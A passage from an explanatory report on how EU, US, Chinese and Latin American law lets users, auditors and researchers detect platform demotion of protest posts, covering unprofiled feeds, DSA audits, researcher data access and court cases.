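The very largest platforms must also offer a feed without profiling, meaning one that ignores the user's past behaviour. Investigators can compare this feed with the usual one. If volunteers regularly find a group's protest posts only in the unprofiled feed, personalised ranking is a likely cause. This comparison would miss a filter that hides the posts from both feeds, as Twitter's holdout experiment missed the effect of the platform's labels.

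The test works only if the feed stays as the volunteer set it. In October 2025, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won an order against Meta because the unprofiled option on Facebook and Instagram was hard to find and keep. The Amsterdam court told Meta to make a user's choice permanent, so that it lasted after the user closed and reopened the app, or pay €100,000 a day up to €5 million, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The order covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta made the changes there in January 2026 while it appealed, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), and the appeal court gave its judgment in March.

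### Risk assessments and yearly audits

The largest platforms must assess each year whether their systems endanger fundamental rights, civic discourse or elections, and reduce the risks they find. A thorough assessment could include a matched comparison that would expose differential demotion. But the company decides how to measure the risk, and it may remove confidential parts before publishing the assessment.

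The European Commission has started to challenge weak assessments. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly analysed how scammers operate, and that the risk had stayed largely the same through four annual reports. It could make a similar case against a platform that never examined how its classifiers treat protest posts. However, fraud is easier to recognise than unfair ranking, and fewer people will defend fraud.

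An independent auditor then checks the company's compliance every year. Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, covering August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. These are the checks they described for the rule that users must be able to choose and change their recommendation settings:

| Platform | What the auditors reported |
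|---|---|
| YouTube | They compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and decided that the settings had an influence |
| Facebook and Instagram | They confirmed that the option existed and was "directly and easily accessible" |
| TikTok | They could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed on evidence that was no stronger. This could discourage auditors who want to keep a client from admitting limits. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical, although the two apps differ. Sixteen months after the audited period ended, the Amsterdam court found fault with the same option that EY had called easy to reach. Meta may have changed its design in between, but the court at least looked at what happened when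 a user closed the app.

The auditors used methods from financial auditing, which suit a system that works the same way from month to month, and a ranker that learns every day may not. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and examined rules on recommendation settings, minors and advertising. Their findings are a reason to distrust a clean audit, but they do not show how well auditors check notices of demotion.

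### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Those who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit groups, can get data that is already public, such as view counts, in a form they can analyse. Academics vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data.

Researchers have needed a lot of litigation to get access to public data. In February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give researchers data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's parliamentary election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). The order took effect immediately, less than eight weeks before the vote. A protest over a police shooting, unlike an election, has no scheduled date that researchers can plan around, and it may be over before anyone has filed a claim.

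X's refusals also contributed to the first fine under the DSA. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X will provide public data free, process applications faster, and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data with software. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then commission an audit. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is contesting the fine in court with support from the US government.

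In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were also in breach of their duty to give researchers public data. Neither company appears to have received a final decision on this, and Meta's November 2026 settlement deals with reporting and complaints.

Internal data is more valuable, and detailed rules for requesting it took effect on 29 October 2025. They mention data on recommendations, moderation systems and experiments with new features, so a researcher could in principle request the records needed to replay a feed. The regulator in the platform's EU home country (Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X) makes the final decision. That can take 80 working days, or about four months, and the company can then ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

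No published study of political demotion seems to have used data obtained this way yet, so it is too early to say whether the rules work. They cover only research on risks within the EU, so a study of how TikTok treats protests in Minneapolis would be hard to justify. Researchers also can't obtain data that the company has deleted. The Commission can order a company to preserve records, as it did in January 2025 for documents about changes to X's recommendation system, but it has to act before the company deletes them.

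### The United States

American users have no general right to learn that a platform has demoted them. Section 230, a 1996 law, also shields platforms from most lawsuits over how they moderate posts. A user in Minneapolis therefore depends on voluntary tools such as X's Under the Hood, which the company can change or withdraw.

The First Amendment limits how far US legislators can regulate moderation. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could moderate political speech and required them to explain some decisions to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts according to its own standards, because this is a form of expression. On that view, a company that openly chose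 to demote protest posts would be exercising a right much like a newspaper editor's.

The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, with no standards of the company's own. This matters for modern rankers. X's system is somewhere in between, because a model learns from users' behaviour but people choose the weights and labels.

Laws that only require disclosure are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, but courts may still block them. Under the Supreme Court's test, courts consider whether a duty to explain decisions would unduly burden the platform's speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

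The First Amendment forbids officials to coerce a platform into suppressing speech. However, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about federal pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown a clear enough link between the officials' actions and the restrictions on their own posts. Users who were never told about a restriction will find it even harder to prove who asked for it.

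In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship", including shadow banning. Like the complaints Human Rights Watch gathered about Palestinian posts, these accounts can't measure how common demotion is. But the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. That might include a platform that demoted political posts after promising never to, though companies can protect themselves by promising less.

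The main proposal for researchers, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would let academics with approved projects get platform data. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

Latin American activists have a stronger legal principle to rely on but little data. According to *Shadow banning*, by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treats expression and its dissemination as inseparable, so a hidden cut in reach can count as a restriction on speech. The study relied mainly on interviews, partly because platforms had closed or limited the tools researchers once used to measure reach.

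### When the regulator wants the posts hidden

China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and some of them are much like the DSA's. Companies must tell users the basic principles of their recommendations and offer a way to turn off personalisation. They may not use algorithms to block information or manipulate search rankings in order to influence public opinion.

The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to place suitable material in prominent positions, such as trending lists and the first screen of an app. A service must register its algorithm with the authorities if it can shape public opinion or has the "capacity for social mobilisation". The second phrase refers to people gathering, which King and colleagues found that censors tried hardest to prevent.

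A Chinese company that demotes reports of a march is therefore more likely to be complying with these rules than breaking them. If it registers the demotion in full, the officials who want the march hidden learn that the system works. The ban on manipulating rankings mainly stops companies from shaping opinion in ways the state has not approved. Disclosure protects dissent only if it reaches someone who is free to object, such as the post's author, an independent court or a researcher who can publish.

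### Could access rights give governments leverage?

Critics of the DSA argue that it has a milder version of the same problem. The Commission judges whether a platform has done enough about "negative effects on civic discourse", a phrase that could cover a false rumour about polling stations or an angry but lawful march. The law's possible remedies include changes to recommendation systems, and its fines are large. A company unsure what the regulator expects might demote heated posts about a protest to be safe, without anyone asking it to. The Commission can also require platforms to respond to a crisis, and governments have often described protests as crises.

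Demands for information can also be a form of pressure. In 2025, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. In August of that year, a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

These are good reasons to separate the duties, because some are more dangerous than others. Notifying an author gives the government no new information. Giving researchers access to data creates some privacy risk, which secure computers and small samples can reduce. A duty to reduce vaguely defined risks gives officials much more influence over what people see. A country could adopt the first two duties without the third and lose little of the evidence about demotion.

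The Irish regulator decides most requests for internal data, so a government elsewhere in the EU can't veto a study of how platforms treated protests against it. But a company's home regulator may be slow, or reluctant to upset a large employer.

The DSA is weakest when the state is behind a demotion. When an authority orders a platform to act against illegal content, the platform must inform the author, but the authority can delay that notice. When an official reports a post and the platform restricts it under its own rules, the platform has to tell the author who complained only if that is "strictly necessary". A minister's office could report a video of a protest, and the author might learn only that somebody had complained. Requiring platforms to name any public body that reports a post would close much of that gap without revealing anything that helps spammers.
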